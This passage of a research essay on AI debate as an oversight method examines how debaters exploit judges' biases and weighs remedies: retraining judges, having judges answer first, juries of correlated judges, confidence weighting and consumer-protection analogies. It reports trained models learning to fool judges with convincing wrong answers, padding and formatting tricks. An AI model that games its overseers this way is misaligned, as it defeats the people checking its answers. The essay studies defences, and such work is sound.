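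The same commenter asked how anyone could find the right value of ε by experiment, since many of the questions have no known answers. A reply suggested giving a sample of questions to larger teams of experts with more time, and counting how often the ordinary judge disagrees with them. This would miss errors that the experts share with the judge. Another suggestion was to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it slightly. That would give roughly the largest ε that still allows useful progress, which might be smaller than the judge's real error rate.

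### Retraining the judge

Developers could collect the verdicts that debaters won by exploiting the judge's biases, label them correctly, and retrain the judge on them.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* compares debate with a related method, the prover-verifier game. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) trained models to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a small judge could check, and trained others to write wrong solutions that would fool it. They retrained the judge between rounds, and it became harder to fool. But they knew the right answers, so they could correct the judge's mistakes. Developers who use debate because they lack the answers can do this only on a sample of questions that they can check some other way. Such a sample would at least let them notice if the judge's verdicts were getting worse.

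Retraining works best against tricks that are easy to describe. Zhou cites researchers who fooled strong judges with trivial snippets of text and then trained judges to resist them. The convincing wrong answers in Zhou's own experiment had no such obvious sign. Whatever a developer teaches the judge, a proposer that is still in training may learn to exploit another weakness, much as firms in Gabaix and Laibson's account invent new fees as buyers learn about the old ones.

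Replacing the judge with a stronger model reduces the problem but does not end it. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the weakest model changed its verdict 32% of the time when the order of the answers changed, compared with 12% to 15% for the strongest group. A measure of bias towards padded answers fell from 0.55 to about 0.13.

### Making the judge answer first

Zhou found a much larger improvement by changing the order in which the judge worked. When the judge saw the proposed answer and was told to recompute the solution, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer first, and accept the proposer's answer only if the two matched, it accepted 1.2%. Zhou then used this procedure to set the reward in training, and the rate at which the judge accepted wrong answers stayed at zero.

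The reason is simple. A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself, so

share of wrong answers accepted ≤ 1 − share of those problems the judge solves.

Zhou had suppressed the proposer's reasoning, so the judge was much better at the problems than the proposer and solved about 93% of those the proposer got wrong. It could therefore accept at most about 7% of the wrong answers.

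A weaker judge would gain less. If it could solve only 30% of the problems, the limit on wrong answers accepted would be 70%, and it would also reject most of the right answers because it couldn't find them itself. Essays and research plans have no single answer to match. The method therefore suits questions where the judge hardly needs a debate, though a judge could still use it on the small questions at the end of a debate.

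### Warning and training judges

A warning before the debate could protect a judge from a trick that the opponent fails to mention. But when Hwang and colleagues gave AI judges instructions meant to counter persuasion, persuasive language still inflated their scores. Larger models weren't much more resistant.

For human judges, Liu and colleagues mention checklists, explicit criteria and training as possible remedies, but they also cite evidence that trained judges still rely too heavily on the first number they hear. The tricks worked on their own participants even though they had practiced on one debate, received feedback, and earned a bonus for a correct verdict. The study didn't test whether warnings help, because the researchers deliberately did not mention bias until participants had voted.

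Anyone who tests training for human judges also has to check that the judges evaluate a model's answers instead of simply trusting them. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed an earlier study in which people who talked to a language model answered factual questions better than either the people or the model alone. People sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a right answer and 5.6 in the others. This suggests that people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise trusted the model. That strategy can raise accuracy without enabling anyone to catch the model's mistakes.

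### Juries

A debater that faces one judge has to find only that judge's weakness. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) argues that systematic errors can let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might prevent this. If one juror likes jargon, another likes length and a third favors whoever speaks first, a trick aimed at one juror wins one vote out of three. But a debater with enough room can use several tricks at once, so a jury may work better with a word limit.

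Voudouris, Witte and Akata predicted that adding jurors wouldn't help if they all shared a bias, and AI jurors turn out to share many errors. *SLMJury* (2026) gives a formula for how much a panel of K judges reduces random variation. Rearranged, it shows that the panel is worth

K ÷ [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

independent judges, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, panels of copies of one Qwen model had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. At 0.95, seven judges are worth 1.04. Panels that mixed different families of models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. In *SLMJury*, the best panel of three judges was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 points more than the best single judge, at about three times the cost.

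Training makes shared errors more dangerous. Suppose three judges each accept 90% of wrong answers that look plausible and 10% of those that don't. If half of all wrong answers look plausible, each judge accepts half of the wrong answers. All three would accept 12.5% of them if their errors were independent, but because the same answers tend to fool all three judges, the figure is about 36%. If training makes every wrong answer look plausible, it rises to 73%, even though the judges haven't changed. Zhou observed a milder version after training, when three judges unanimously accepted 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected from independent errors. Training a model directly against the panel didn't solve the problem either.

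Another proposal is to give more weight to more confident jurors. AISI suggests testing this by giving more weight to the verdicts each person is more confident in, and to people whose confidence better predicts their accuracy. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, 61.3% of human verdicts were right after a debate. Of the verdicts given with at least 75 out of 100 confidence, 74% were right. Raising the cutoff to 85 increased this to only 75% and left 27.6% of the verdicts, so a developer would pay for nearly four verdicts for each one it used.

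Those debaters had never been rewarded for making a judge confident. In Carro and colleagues' study, a lone consultant made people considerably more confident but no more accurate, so a trained debater might learn to do the same to the jurors with the most weight.

Mixed juries of people and AI models have shown little benefit so far. When people discussed a debate with two AI models, one assigned to each side, their accuracy rose from 54% to 57%, which could easily be chance. Carro and colleagues also note that their debaters defended fixed claims, whereas Voudouris, Witte and Akata think what matters is how a jury copes with the worst claims an opponent could find.

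### Research on human judges

Researchers have only begun to study these remedies on people. AISI's agenda includes pooling verdicts, discussion among judges and help from weaker AI models. It also covers how long judges should think. In theory, they should decide quickly when a question is either very easy or too hard for more thought to help. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, sets out a wider program on five weaknesses of human supervision: biased judgment, conflicting values, limited attention, difficulty imagining what would have happened otherwise, and lack of expertise. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal by some of the same researchers, covers how developers should correct the ratings they already use, since adding an irrelevant third option, for example, can change which of two answers a person prefers.

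The UK institute's own safety plan for debate still lists protocols that limit systematic human error among its open problems.

### What consumer protection suggests

Governments have tried to protect buyers by educating them, requiring firms to disclose charges, and capping those charges. Each approach has a rough counterpart in debate.

| For buyers | For judges | An important difference |
|---|---|---|
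| Teach people about hidden charges | Retrain or warn the judge | Consumer campaigns reach only some buyers, but developers can copy a retrained AI judge into every debate |
| Make every seller show the full price | Flag tricks to the judge | A regulator can check a price, but deciding whether an argument is misleading may be as hard as the original question |
| Cap a fee | Limit what debaters can write | A lower fee costs the buyer nothing directly, but a word limit also removes true arguments |

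In the hotel model, teaching some guests raises the price for the others. By contrast, in a jury of three who all favor long answers, teaching one juror neither helps nor harms anyone, because the padded answer still wins two votes to one. Teaching a second juror changes the verdict.

Disclosure rules spare sellers the risk of being the first to show a full price. Debaters mostly don't face a similar risk, so requiring them to flag each other's tricks would add little unless the judge could tell an accurate warning from a false one.

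Caps are the closest match, because they work even if the buyer or judge learns nothing. But debaters seem to find substitutes, such as the bold type in Kenton and colleagues' experiments, faster than card issuers did after the 2009 limits on their fees.

A developer has one advantage over a regulator, because it can train the same model under several sets of rules and compare the results on problems with known answers. Congress, by contrast, overturned the overdraft rule before anyone could see its effects.
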